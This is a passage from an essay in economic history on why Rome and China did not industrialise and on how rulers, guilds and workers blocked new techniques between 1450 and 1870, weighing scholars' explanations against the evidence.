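| Stones for a horse mill | 1,500 |
| Stones for a water mill | 2,000 |

The same edict capped the price of a male slave aged 16 to 40 at 30,000 denarii. Suppose one slave with a hand mill grinds 4 kg an hour and a water mill grinds 20. The water mill then does the work of five slaves. If one slave tends it, the owner needs four fewer, who would be worth 120,000 denarii at the capped price. He still has to pay for the wheel, the building and the channel, and no price for these survives. He also needs a suitable stream and enough grain to keep the mill busy. Where he has both, the price of slaves is a reason to build the mill.

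The timing is also wrong for the slavery argument. Mills were spreading by the first century AD, when slaves were still plentiful. If slaves had made mills pointless, mills should have spread only once slaves became scarce, as Munro says they did. They may have spread mainly in the provinces, where slaves were fewer than in Italy, and counting sites can't rule this out. But by the third century there were mills in Rome itself, on the Janiculum hill. Romans also used slaves and machines together. In his second-century novel *The Golden Ass*, Apuleius describes a bakery where branded slaves work beside the animals that turn the mills.

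In *Romae Industriae*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok draws a parallel with the American South. Slave owners there quickly adopted the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, although they could have made slaves do the job by hand. The gin made cotton so profitable that they bought more slaves.

Slavery may still have made machines less attractive than they would have been if labour were expensive. *Ancient Mining Techniques* reports that slaves worked the Rio Tinto wheels partly because a draught animal ate more and cost more than a slave, and because there was no room for animals underground. Economists who explain Britain's machines by its high wages would expect a society with many slaves to invent fewer machines. The Reaction essay notes that Rome shows no sign of the labour shortage this theory requires.

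The argument also has a cultural version, in which free Romans came to despise manual work because slaves did so much of it, and a slave who found a better method could expect his owner to take the profit. The effect is hard to measure, and some slaves did have something to gain, because their owners let them keep savings and buy their freedom. If this version is right, slavery reduced the number of people looking for improvements, but it didn't stop owners from buying a machine that already worked.

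### Coal, cylinders and the spinning wheel

The Romans who built Barbegal were interested in machines, so their failure to industrialise needs another explanation. Devereaux looks instead at what Britain had and Rome lacked. Romans burned some coal, but they mostly used wood and charcoal and had no reason to dig deep coal mines. The deep mines they did drain produced mainly precious metals, so they never had cheap fuel at a mine that needed pumping. They also had no cylinders suitable for a steam engine, and they spun thread by hand with a drop spindle, so an engine would have had no spinning machines to drive.

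Tabarrok replies that the empire had plenty of coal and plenty of demand for heat. Some Roman kilns fired 40,000 pots at once, and a hill in Rome is made from the remains of more than 53 million oil jars. But a potter in southern Gaul or Spain gained little from coal in Britain when he could burn local wood. Tabarrok's point that the Romans had many uses for rotary power is stronger, but a steam engine would have had to compete with the water wheel for those uses.

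Devereaux's argument about cylinders is weaker than his argument about fuel. Roman craftsmen made small bronze cylinders for pumps, and the first Newcomen engines had cast brass cylinders. A Roman copy would have been ruinously expensive, but perhaps not impossible.

Crawford objects to the whole method. He finds it implausible that people would still be living in a pre-industrial world 300 or 1,000 years later if Britain had had very little coal, because eighteenth-century inventors were making progress on so many unrelated problems at once. In his view, Rome was behind on nearly everything that drives progress, including wealth, materials, scientific method, communication and finance. It had no cast iron, printing press, windmill or mechanical clock. He thinks the Romans might have industrialised within centuries if their empire had lasted, by roughly the same steps that Europeans later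 took.

Crawford's thought experiment rests on his sense of what is plausible, so it can't establish what would have happened without coal. But his explanation of Rome doesn't depend on that experiment. A society might find a substitute for one missing ingredient, but if it lacks a dozen, several of which depend on each other, it is far from industrialising by any route. He and Devereaux agree that Rome lacked the means to industrialise, but they disagree about how many other routes were open to a society that had them.

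Tabarrok asks why Romans lacked the things on Crawford's list, when they had the materials for most of them. They had wine and olive presses, for example, but nobody turned one into a printing press. He concludes that Rome was short of ideas and of a culture that encouraged them. The printing press isn't the best example, because Romans had no paper. A press would have saved the copyist's labour, but books printed on papyrus or parchment would still have been expensive.

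The spinning wheel is a better example. As far as anyone knows, no Roman built one, although it needs only wood and cord, and spinning took up at least 80 per cent of the labour in making cloth from fibre. Devereaux argues that Roman looms were too slow to use all the thread that spinning wheels could produce, but a household didn't need to make more thread to benefit. If a piece of cloth took 80 hours of spinning and 20 of weaving, a wheel that doubled the spinner's speed would cut the total from 100 hours to 60 on the same loom.

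This looks like a case where nobody thought of the improvement, as with the flying shuttle. Romans did understand that methods could be improved. Pliny dated one new kind of screw press to the previous hundred years and a smaller one to the previous 22, so he and his readers knew that methods were changing in their own time. Romans looked for improvements in some trades but seem to have overlooked them in others, such as spinning. Women and slaves did most of the spinning, and few inventors consulted them.

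Lack of means is the best-supported explanation for why Greece and Rome did not develop steam power and factory machinery, and poor returns would have discouraged anyone who overcame that lack. The mills and mines are evidence against contentment as an explanation, and the evidence that inventions were blocked is little more than a story about a glass that never existed. Crawford's broad version of lack of means is less convincing, because China under the Song dynasty had most of the things on his list, including cast iron, printing, the compass and the spinning wheel, and did not industrialise.

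## China from the Song to the Qing: an early lead without industrialisation

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), an emperor bought a large quantity of fast-ripening rice from Indochina and made it available to farmers in the Yangzi valley, who used it to grow two or even three crops a year. Of the 68 major farm tools that appeared in China between 221 BC and modern times, 35 date from 961 to 1279 and only four from 1369 to 1644, according to a count cited by the economist Justin Yifu Lin in *The Needham Puzzle* (1995). Chinese farmers had plainly been interested in better methods, so anyone explaining the later stall has to say what changed.

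### Iron, coal and a spinning machine

The most quoted evidence of the Song lead is an estimate of iron output. The historian Robert Hartwell, in *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries* (1962), put it at about 75,000 tons in 1078. He worked from two lists of tax receipts, which disagree wildly. One region paid a third of a ton on one list and 203 tons on the other. Hartwell concluded that the lists covered separate parts of the industry, one that the state regulated and one that it left alone. He believed that both paid a tenth of their output in tax, so he multiplied the receipts by ten and added an allowance for missing entries:

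35,638 (regulated) + 2,166 (missing entries) + 36,787 (unregulated) = 74,591 tons

He had some evidence that the tax took about a tenth of output. In 1084 officials expected the mines and smelters of Xuzhou to produce 2,340 tons, and the tax they had paid in 1078 was 206 tons, about 9 percent of that. Ironworks attached to mints and army units seem to have paid no tax, and counterfeiters avoided it, so he thought the true total might be twice as high. He later estimated it at about 125,000 tons.

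Teaching materials such as Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* give this figure as fact. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, finds it credible but Hartwell's method seriously flawed. The state's quota receipts for 1078 come to only about 3,300 tonnes, and the rest of the estimate is based on assumptions. Comparisons with Europe are no more reliable, including the claim, which Lin repeats, that China made five or six times as much iron per head. The industry was certainly large, though. A Song blast furnace six metres high still stands near Handan in northern China, in one of two neighbouring prefectures that supplied over three-quarters of the state's quota iron.

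The evidence that the Song smelted iron with coal is better. The poet Su Shi described a furnace near Xuzhou, where a search had turned up coal in the winter of 1078–79, and he mentioned the stink of the blast. Radiocarbon tests also support this. Iron takes up carbon from its fuel, and coal is so old that its radioactive carbon has decayed, so iron made with coal appears far too old. Three castings from the Song and the Mongol Yuan dynasty that followed gave ages of between 11,500 and 13,900 years. Wagner thinks it unlikely that founders used the coal only to remelt the iron, because remelting took much less fuel and small foundries found charcoal more convenient. In England, Abraham Darby first made a commercial success of smelting with coal in 1709, over six centuries after the find near Xuzhou. The Chinese hadn't forgotten the technique in the meantime, since Wagner reports that coal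 was still the normal fuel for iron in north China under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644).

The most striking machine is described in a farming treatise that the official Wang Zhen finished in 1313. A large water wheel drove a belt that spun 32 spindles, and the machine could process about 60 kg of hemp or ramie thread in 24 hours. Wang Zhen wrote that it was common beside streams in the hemp districts of the northern plain. Lin considers it as advanced as anything in Europe until about 1700.

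But the machine did only part of a spinner's job. Hemp and ramie have long fibres, which workers joined end to end by hand before the machine twisted and wound the thread. Cotton fibres are short, so a spinner has to draw them out evenly while twisting, which was hard to mechanise. From the fourteenth century on, cotton replaced hemp as the ordinary person's cloth. Nobody seems to have adapted the machine to cotton, and by the seventeenth century people had forgotten it. The machine was no longer profitable when its owners gave it up, because demand for hemp cloth had fallen and it could not spin cotton.

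### Needham's question and the first answers

Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist, became interested in the history of Chinese science in 1937 through Chinese students he had befriended. From 1954, he and his collaborators documented that history in the many volumes of *Science and Civilisation in China*. He asked why China had once been so far ahead of other civilisations and why it no longer was.

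The German sociologist Max Weber had already proposed an answer in 1915, arguing that China lacked the mentality capitalism needed because Confucians sought to adapt to the world rather than master it. This is the contentment explanation, and the history of Chinese merchants counts against it. Lin points out that although law and doctrine ranked merchants last among the four classes, rich merchants mixed with the nobility almost as equals as early as the second century BC. Officials may have written about trade with contempt, much as Cicero did, but gentry families later owned most of the big businesses, and after 1451 merchants could buy an office or an academic degree.

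Needham blamed the bureaucracy. He thought China needed officials to run its irrigation works, and that these officials helped science at first but kept merchants weak. In Europe, he argued, competing states and a decaying feudal order let a commercial class rise, and modern science rose with it. The historian R. Bin Wong notes that Needham researched Chinese politics far less thoroughly than Chinese science. Wen-yuan Qian similarly argued in 1985 that an empire with one ideology could suppress new ideas more effectively than Europe's rival churches and states.

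Lin doubts that the suppression worked well enough. The philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) taught that people are equal and know right from wrong by intuition, contrary to official doctrine. The court banned his teaching three times, yet his followers founded hundreds of academies. This shows that an unorthodox movement could survive in Ming China, though not that anyone there had much reason to study physics.

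### Elvin's high-level equilibrium trap

In a 1972 essay and his 1973 book *The Pattern of the Chinese Past*, the historian Mark Elvin proposed that Chinese farming and trade had become too efficient to need machines. He called this a high-level equilibrium trap.

First, the amount of land is fixed, and farmers keep finding better ways to combine the tools, seeds and manure they already have, until the land yields as much as pre-industrial methods allow. Meanwhile the population grows. Take a valley like the earlier one, where each person needs 10 sacks of grain a year, and suppose its farmers already use all of these methods as well as possible.

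| People | Largest possible harvest | Sacks needed as food | Surplus per head | Sacks added by one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 225 | 3,000 | 2,250 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 324 | 3,600 | 3,240 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 5 |

As the valley fills up, the surplus that could have paid for machines or manufactured goods shrinks to nothing. Each extra worker also adds less output, so labour becomes cheap. If a machine costs 40 coins a year and replaces two spinners, the owner saves 20 coins a year when each spinner costs 30, but loses 10 when each costs 15.

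Trade removed another reason to invent. When one province ran short of cloth or grain, merchants brought some from another by canal and river, so a shortage rarely lasted long enough to make a new technique worth developing. Elvin added that in such a large economy, only an enormous change in demand put any pressure on producers.

This is a "no payoff" explanation, since in Elvin's account spinners and merchants turn down machines only because they would lose money on them. Robert Allen later used similar reasoning to argue that high wages and cheap coal made machines profitable in Britain.

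Cotton production in the Yangzi delta shows how cheap labour could be. The historian Philip Huang (2023), in *Revisiting "the Great Divergence"*, cites estimates that growing, spinning and weaving a mu of cotton (about a sixth of an acre) took 160 to 180 days, while a mu of rice took 10. The cotton was worth only three or four times as much as the rice, so each day's work earned far less. Families managed because wives, children and grandparents did much of the work for no wage, and farms that hired labourers could not compete with them. People who worked 170 days for the income of 40 days in the rice fields were probably not content. They did it because they were short of land and had no other way to earn extra income.

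### Objections to the trap

The philosopher Daniel Little, in *The High-level Equilibrium Trap*, objects that Elvin assumes what he should explain, since the harvest has a ceiling only because he holds techniques fixed. A better seed or a cheap pump would raise it, and the diagram gives no reason why a farmer couldn't find one. Little therefore separates the trap into independent claims, chiefly that China had no surplus to invest and that its labour was too cheap for machines to save money.

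The claim about the surplus is the weaker of the two. Little cites the economist Kang Chao, who pointed out that a valley could reach the bottom row of the table only if everyone shared the harvest equally. In the top row, one more worker already adds only as much as he eats, so a landowner who paid wages would stop hiring there, with half the harvest left over. China had many landlords, moneylenders and tax collectors, and by one estimate that Little quotes, about 30 per cent of rural output was available for them to invest. If so, we need to know why they spent it on other things.

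Cheap labour is a better explanation for the slowdown after the Song, but the dates don't fit. War and disease cut China's population sharply in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Lin cites Chao's figures, which show farmland per person rising from 5.5 mu around 1100 to 8.7 mu in the 1390s. Peace had returned by then and labour was scarcer, so if cheap labour had caused the slowdown, inventors should have gone back to labour-saving tools. Instead they produced four new farm tools in the whole Ming period, and two of those needed more labour. Lin adds that even in the crowded 1920s, farming families averaged only six weeks a year free of field work, and were short of hands whenever they had to harvest one crop and plant the next at the same time.

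By the 1770s, however, farmland had fallen to 3.3 mu per person, and Elvin's argument about wages is much more plausible for that period. It may help to explain why the Chinese of the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) did not mechanise cotton, but it cannot explain why invention slowed four centuries earlier.

### Chance inventions and examinations

Lin's own answer starts from how people invent. He treats every attempt to do something differently as a draw from a lottery, in which most tickets are worse than the existing method and a few are better. Before modern science, he argues, farmers and craftsmen drew these tickets by accident in the course of their work. A country with more of them therefore drew more. If each attempt has a chance *p* of beating the current method, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts will do so is

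1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, a million attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one improvement, and two million give 86 per cent. Until about 1300 China had roughly twice as many people as Europe, so it should have invented more. Henrich applied much the same reasoning to Tasmania.

But each success makes the next one harder, because there is a better method to beat. If *p* falls to one in ten million, two million attempts give only an 18 per cent chance. Lin thinks this happened in China after the Song burst of invention, and would otherwise have happened in Europe too. In his view, Europeans avoided it because they turned to deliberate experiment, in which one person can make thousands of attempts in a year, and because science kept improving each attempt's chance of success.

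Lin argues that China had the talent for this, but that the civil service examinations drew it towards government office, which brought more honour and wealth than any other career. To qualify, a boy had to memorise classics that ran to 431,286 characters, which took about six years at 200 a day, and then read commentaries several times as long. If he passed, official duties took up his time. A Song emperor wrote a poem to encourage such boys, promising that they would find houses of gold and girls with faces like jade in their books. There was plenty of ambition, but the greatest rewards were for literary study, which left China without enough people trained in mathematics and experiment, a lack of means in the terms used here.

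Lin's theory explains the timing of the slowdown better than Elvin's does. It is less convincing about the start of industrialisation, since he concedes that historians still dispute whether science contributed much to the British inventions of the eighteenth century. Kay's flying shuttle, for example, owed nothing to physics. Most examination candidates also failed, often repeatedly, and many had to find other work. The examinations alone don't explain why so few of them tinkered with looms. Lin also never tests whether people were content with what they had. He assumes that people always want more, and concludes that any shortage of new techniques must come from the supply of ideas.

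### Coal, colonies and the date of the divergence

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz disputed that China had fallen behind before industrialisation. He compared England with the Yangzi delta, the rich region around modern Shanghai, because an average for all of China would include many poor provinces. He found that as late as 1800 the two had similar living standards and equally free markets, and both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre.

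England escaped, he argued, by two pieces of luck. It had coal close to its towns and water transport, and by 1815 replacing that coal with firewood would have taken some 15 million acres of extra woodland. It also had the Americas, where slaves grew sugar and cotton for it. Replacing American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of sheep pasture, more than all Britain's farmland. In China, the best coal lay in the north-west, more than a thousand kilometres from the delta, and the inland provinces that had sold the delta rice and raw cotton began to use more of both themselves.

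In an earlier paper, Pomeranz argued that eighteenth-century handicrafts did not have to develop into industry anywhere, and that England could as easily have turned out like Flanders. On this view, there is no Chinese failure to explain, of motivation or anything else.

Later estimates suggest that the divergence began earlier than Pomeranz had argued. In 2011 Robert Allen, Debin Ma and colleagues compared wages and found that unskilled workers in eighteenth-century Beijing, Suzhou and Canton lived about as well as those in the poorer cities of Europe, and far worse than those in London. Li Bozhong and Jan Luiten van Zanden calculated in 2012 that output per head in Holland in 1820 was about twice that of Songjiang, one of the richest parts of the delta. According to Huang, Pomeranz moved the divergence back to the middle of the eighteenth century or earlier because of this study. Estimates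 of national income by Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li (2018) suggest that Song China led the world, and that even the delta fell behind the richest parts of Europe during the eighteenth century.

Li and Pomeranz still maintain that the delta's farm workers were as productive as Europe's. Huang objects that Li gets this result by counting the women's spinning and weaving as industry, which leaves only the men's better-paid field work in the farm figures. He has a good case, since a cotton farm could not have survived without both kinds of work.

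An earlier date for the divergence weakens Pomeranz's argument but does not refute it. If north-west Europe was already richer by 1750, something other than steam and American cotton had made it so. But it could still have run out of land and fuel, as the Dutch did, so coal may have mattered a great deal to what happened next.

### The end of the treasure voyages

People who think China lost the will to advance usually point to the treasure fleets. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven voyages for the Ming court, sailing as far as Arabia and East Africa with up to 27,000 men per voyage. The court then stopped sending the fleets, two generations before the Portuguese reached India.

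The decision was less sudden than the story suggests. The Yongle emperor, who had started the voyages, suspended them in 1421. His son cancelled them on taking the throne in 1424, with the support of Xia Yuanji, a finance minister whom Yongle had jailed for objecting to the cost of his Mongolian campaigns. The next emperor sent one more fleet, and his successors sent none. Statement's *A Look Back* reports the historian Edward Dreyer's view that Confucian officials opposed trade and foreign travel on principle, and that their resistance was decisive. Their principles probably mattered, but Xia also had a budget to balance. Besides the fleets, Yongle had been paying for a new capital at Beijing and for wars in Mongolia and Vietnam.

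No full financial accounts of the voyages survive, so nobody can say exactly how much money they lost. The fleets took out silk, porcelain and other gifts, and brought back envoys, luxuries and enough pepper and dyewood for the government to pay part of its officials' and soldiers' wages with them for decades. The voyages evidently earned something, but their main purpose was to have foreign rulers acknowledge the emperor, and the court deliberately gave generously in return. The fleets also followed routes that merchants already knew, so stopping the voyages did not end a search for new lands.

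The Ming state made a similar decision about iron. Wagner describes a government ironworks at Zunhua, near Beijing, whose yearly quota of 125 tonnes had a market value of 2,700 taels of silver in 1581 but cost over 10,000 to produce. An official recommended closing it, and the court agreed. Private ironmasters carried on, so the closure isn't evidence that the Chinese had lost interest in iron.

Private merchants also traded overseas, though for a long time this was illegal. The first Ming emperor had banned private voyages in 1371, more than thirty years before Zheng He sailed, and people along the south-east coast responded by smuggling. In 1567 the court finally allowed merchants to sail from a port in Fujian province. It licensed about fifty ships a year at first and around a hundred by the 1590s, and many of them took silk to Manila to exchange for American silver. The ban is a case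 of the state blocking people who wanted to trade. The end of the treasure voyages shows at most that officials did not want to pay for expeditions, and it is poor evidence about what anyone else in China wanted.

### Why no steam engine?

The economic historian Kent Deng asked a narrower version of Needham's question in a 2004 article, *Why did the Chinese never develop a steam engine?* Chinese craftsmen had some of the parts. Smiths used box bellows with a piston that blew air on both strokes. Wang Zhen's treatise describes furnace bellows in which a crank and rods converted a water wheel's rotation into back-and-forth movement. Needham noticed that later steam engines used the same arrangement in reverse.

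However, Newcomen's engine of 1712 worked without a crank, using a large, well-fitting cylinder and the idea that air will push a piston into a vacuum. Europeans had worked out that idea by experiment in the previous seventy years, and no Chinese writer is known to have reached it independently. The steam engine fits Lin's account better than the flying shuttle does, because it is the British invention that most clearly depended on experimental science.

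Chinese mine owners also had less use for a pump. Pomeranz observes that the mines of north-west China were mostly dry, and that the miners needed ventilation because their main danger was fire and explosion. An inventor there would have had the cheap fuel that Devereaux thinks an engine needed, but little water to pump.

The Chinese built a steam engine soon after they had a reason to. According to an essay from the University of Houston, China had no steam power in 1839, when the first of two wars with Britain began, and British steam gunboats helped to defeat China. During the civil war that followed, a general named Zeng set two engineers to work on steam. In 1864 they launched a 26-foot boat that made seven miles an hour on the Yangzi. They knew from Western examples that such an engine would work, which Newcomen had not, so their success doesn't show that earlier Chinese craftsmen could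 have invented one. But they succeeded within a few years, during a war that killed some twenty million people.

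## Rulers, guilds and workers who blocked new techniques, 1450 to 1870

The Ming ban on private voyages is a better example of blocking than anything from Greece or Rome, because it stopped people from doing what they plainly wanted to do. A ruler taxes his subjects and should gain when they grow richer, so such bans are puzzling. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that a ruler may also lose his throne because of a new technique. They call this the political replacement effect.

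A new technique can enrich merchants or manufacturers, who may then use their money to compete for power. It can also bring workers together in towns, where revolt is easier to organise. Even a change that looks harmless can make a ruler's army less useful, because he posted his soldiers in the regions he knew to be dangerous, and after the change he no longer knows where the next revolt will start. His subjects might promise him a share of the gains if he allows the change, but he can't make them keep the promise once he has lost power.

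By the same reasoning, people who expect to stay in power have less to fear from losing money, because they can tax those who gain. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of British landowners, who supported industrialisation even though it was bad for land values.

### The ruler's choice

Suppose a ruler collects 100 coins a year, and a new technique would raise output, and so his revenue, by 10 per cent. If refusing it guarantees he keeps his throne, he should accept only if his chance of surviving the change is at least 100/110, or about 91 per cent, so a one-in-ten risk of losing power is enough to make him refuse.

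His tax rate makes no difference, because it scales both sides of the comparison equally. Income that doesn't grow with the technique makes him more cautious. If he also draws 100 coins a year from estates worked by serfs, he is comparing 200 coins with 210, and a risk of one in twenty is enough to put him off.

Refusing can be dangerous too, since subjects may replace a ruler who keeps them poor. Acemoglu and Robinson write the two chances of staying in power as

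if he accepts: ½ + μ

if he refuses: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

μ is the ruler's advantage over his challengers, which is γ times as large if nothing changes. Output with the technique is α times output without it, so the last term is the support he loses by withholding the gain. Neither chance can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The ruler accepts the technique if α times the upper chance is at least as large as the lower one. The table uses α = 1.1 and γ = 2.

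| Ruler's position | μ | Chance of staying if he accepts | Chance if he refuses | Expected revenue if he accepts | Expected revenue if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 0 | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 |
| Slight advantage | 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 66 | 60 |
| Strong but not secure | 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 88 | 100 |
| Secure | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 |

The weakest ruler accepts new techniques because his subjects will probably throw him out if he doesn't. The secure ruler accepts them because nothing can dislodge him. Only the ruler who is strong but not secure refuses them, because he is safe only as long as nothing changes.

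Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why some European countries industrialised later than others. British landowners controlled Parliament and gave up power so gradually that they had little to fear from factories. The Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility, opposed industry in the east until the 1850s, when they began to secure their position by allying with industrialists. The emperors of Austria and Russia had few formal limits on their power but feared revolution. Francis I of Austria refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". On an index that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, British industrial output per head rose from 10 in 1750 to 64 in 1860, while Austria-Hungary's rose from 7 to 11 and Russia's from 6 to 8.

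Francis's remark is good evidence of his motive, but the Russian case is less clear than Acemoglu and Robinson suggest. Russia built at least two railway lines under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, though they write that it built only one. He opened a short line near St Petersburg in 1837, and then overruled his finance minister to build one of about 650 km to Moscow.

It is also hard to judge how secure a ruler was without looking at what he did. A tsar who appointed every minister himself looks more entrenched than a British lord, so someone who knew only the two countries' constitutions might have expected the tsar to welcome railways. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that their readings of these countries are speculative.

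### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the 1450s, but Muslims in Istanbul had no officially approved press until the 1720s. The usual explanation is that in 1485 Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script, which was used to write Ottoman Turkish, and that in 1515 his son Selim I renewed the ban, with death as the penalty.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain why a sultan might have wanted this. Religious scholars persuaded people that the sultan had a right to rule and to collect taxes. In the sixteenth century the chief religious jurist declared that a tithe could lawfully be as much as half the crop. The scholars' authority depended on teaching in person, with each student reading a text aloud to his master, and cheap books would have let people learn without them. Suppose the sultan collects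 20 per cent of an output of 1,000, or 200. If printing raises output to 1,050 but weakens the scholars so much that he can collect only 18 per cent, he gets 189.

The same theory explains why the Ottomans adopted guns quickly, since guns made taxes easier to collect. It also fits the sultans' decision to let Jews print in Hebrew from 1493 and Armenians in their own alphabet from the 1560s, because neither competed with Muslim scholars. Coşgel and colleagues argue that by the 1720s powerful local families had become another source of support, so the sultan could relent.

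But the ban may never have existed. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces it to a rumour that began in Europe. Her former teacher Ann Blair (2023) summarises what she found. André Thevet, a Frenchman who knew no Arabic, first reported the ban in a book of 1584 and offered no evidence. Schwartz found only two decrees by sultans about printing, and neither banned it. In 1588 Murad III told his officials to protect European merchants importing printed books. In 1727 Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, permission to print in Istanbul.

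Coşgel and colleagues concede that nobody has produced the edict of 1485, but they still think the sultans severely restricted printing. They cite the promise in the decree of 1727 to unveil the technique "like a bride" and never hide it again. The travellers' reports collected in *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse 2009) are better evidence. The sixteenth-century traveller Nicolas de Nicolay wrote that the Ottomans did not let Jewish printers use Turkish or Arabic. Count Marsigli, an Italian who spoke Ottoman Turkish and had lived among the sultan's soldiers as a prisoner, denied that there was a ban. But he also reported that Turks had turned away Christians and Jews who wanted to print for profit, because printing would have ruined the 90,000 copyists of Istanbul.

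Marsigli's number of copyists is hard to believe. But if the rest of his account is right, some people were ready to print and others stopped them, whether or not a decree banned it. Printing would then be a case of blocking, but the motive would be to protect jobs rather than a sultan's fear for his throne.

The restriction was not complete either. Athanasios Dabbās printed Christian texts in Arabic script in Aleppo from 1706 to 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents block-printed tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or they may be forgeries.

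Events after 1727 suggest that blocking wasn't the only thing that held printing back. The chief religious jurist approved Müteferrika's press, and senior judges oversaw the proofreading. Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) reports that high-ranking scholars revived the press more than once after Müteferrika died in 1747. This shows that scholars weren't bound to oppose printing, though it isn't evidence of what they had wanted two centuries earlier. Yet Müteferrika printed only about sixteen works, and Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of printing in the region's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking lands to the nineteenth century.

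If a ban had been holding back eager printers and readers, more people should have followed Müteferrika. One reason they didn't may be that the sultan still forbade books on religious law, theology, the Koran and the traditions of the Prophet, which would probably have sold best. Another is that few people could read. Coşgel and colleagues cite estimates that even around 1800 only 2 or 3 per cent of Ottomans were literate, though they add that a shortage of printed books may have kept literacy low. Weak demand probably explains much of the delay after 1727, and perhaps some of it before.

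### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's rulers supposedly went further and gave up a weapon their armies had already mastered. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and local smiths soon copied them. Gunners fought in the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa family to power in the early seventeenth century. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then went back to the sword. The shogun, the country's military ruler, brought gunsmiths under his control from 1607 and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought that the samurai, the warrior class, resented a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. He offered the story as a reason to hope that countries could give up nuclear weapons.

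Historians of Japan have objected that the Japanese kept their guns. The shogun and the regional lords had armouries full of them, and both sides used them in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes farmers who used guns to keep wild animals off their crops. In the 1680s the shogun's officials set out to register the guns in villages.

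After Shimabara, Japan had no major war for two centuries, so nobody had much reason to pay for better guns. Japanese smiths went on making matchlocks while European armies changed to flintlocks, which were quicker to fire and worked better in wet weather. This is mostly a "no payoff" explanation. Perrin was right that the government controlled who could make and own guns, but the Tokugawa had won power by force and had reason to want that control even if they had no love of swords. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly interpret Tokugawa limits on foreign trade as a cautious regime's attempt to stay in power.

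### Lee's knitting frame and the guilds

William Lee, a clergyman from Nottinghamshire, built a machine for knitting stockings in 1589. According to the traditional story, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because his machine would make beggars of her poorer subjects, who knitted by hand. The version of her reply writers usually quote comes from much later books. In another version of the story, she found his woollen stockings too coarse and asked for silk ones.

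Neither version amounts to a ban, because Lee was still free to use his frame, much as Vespasian's engineer was free to offer his device to somebody else. Lee lost the right to stop others from copying it, and with it much of his reward. He took his machines to France, where Henry IV offered him support, but an assassin killed Henry in 1610 and Lee died a few years later. Lee's brother brought most of the frames back to England. By the 1660s framework knitters had a royal charter, so the refusal delayed their industry by a few decades at most.

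Guilds could do more damage than Elizabeth did. The ribbon loom, which spread from the Netherlands in the early seventeenth century, let one worker weave a dozen or more ribbons at once. Ribbon makers' guilds persuaded many German towns to forbid it, and in 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout his lands. But in the 1660s the merchant Emanuel Hoffmann had brought one from the Netherlands to Basel, a Swiss city that the emperor did not control. The guild there also protested, but the city council sided with the merchants, and Basel became one of Europe's main producers of ribbon. This is strong evidence of blocking, because the same machine was profitable just outside the area covered by the ban.

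Historians disagree about how typical the ribbon makers were. Stephan Epstein argued in a 1998 article that guilds on the whole helped techniques to spread, because they organised apprenticeships and because journeymen carried skills from town to town. Sheilagh Ogilvie is much more critical, arguing in *The European Guilds* (2019) that guilds accepted innovations that suited their members and fought those that threatened them. Both could be right about the same guild, since masters who taught their apprentices well still had good reason to fight a loom that did ten people's work. Epstein's evidence makes it unlikely that guilds stopped technical progress in general.

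### Workers against machines

Workers without a strong guild sometimes broke machines. In Nottinghamshire, knitters smashed about a thousand stocking frames descended from Lee's in the first year or so of the Luddite protests, which began in 1811. Most were angry about low pay and shoddy stockings rather than a new technique, since knitters had used such frames for generations. In Yorkshire, however, the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked machines that were about to replace them. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent in thousands of soldiers.

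The best evidence that new machines caused unrest comes from English farms. Labourers used to spend much of the winter threshing grain by hand, and threshing machines took that work away when there was little else to do. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers broke machines, burned barns and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth located threshing machines from newspaper advertisements that farmers had placed before the riots, often to sell a farm and its equipment. They compared these locations with records of about 3,000 incidents and found that about 26 per cent of parishes with a machine had a riot, against about 14 per cent of those without one.

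This gap alone doesn't show that the machines caused the riots. Farmers may have bought machines where labourers were already demanding or hard to find. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the share of heavy soil in each parish, which affected whether farmers bought a machine but did not depend on the mood of their workers. Parishes whose soil made threshing machines more likely also had more riots, which suggests that the machines were a cause. The method assumes that soil affected unrest only through the machines, which is open to doubt because soil also influences crops and wages. But they also found that machines led to less unrest where labourers could easily find other work, as one would expect if people were rioting over lost jobs.

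Breaking threshing machines seems to have worked for a time. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 387 broken machines and concluded that farmers did not bring them back on the old scale. In response to the machine-breaking, the courts hanged 19 people and sentenced about 500 to transportation to Australia. The labourers had delayed the spread of one machine in parts of rural England, but there is no sign that machine-breakers held back British industry as a whole.

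### When rivals adopt first

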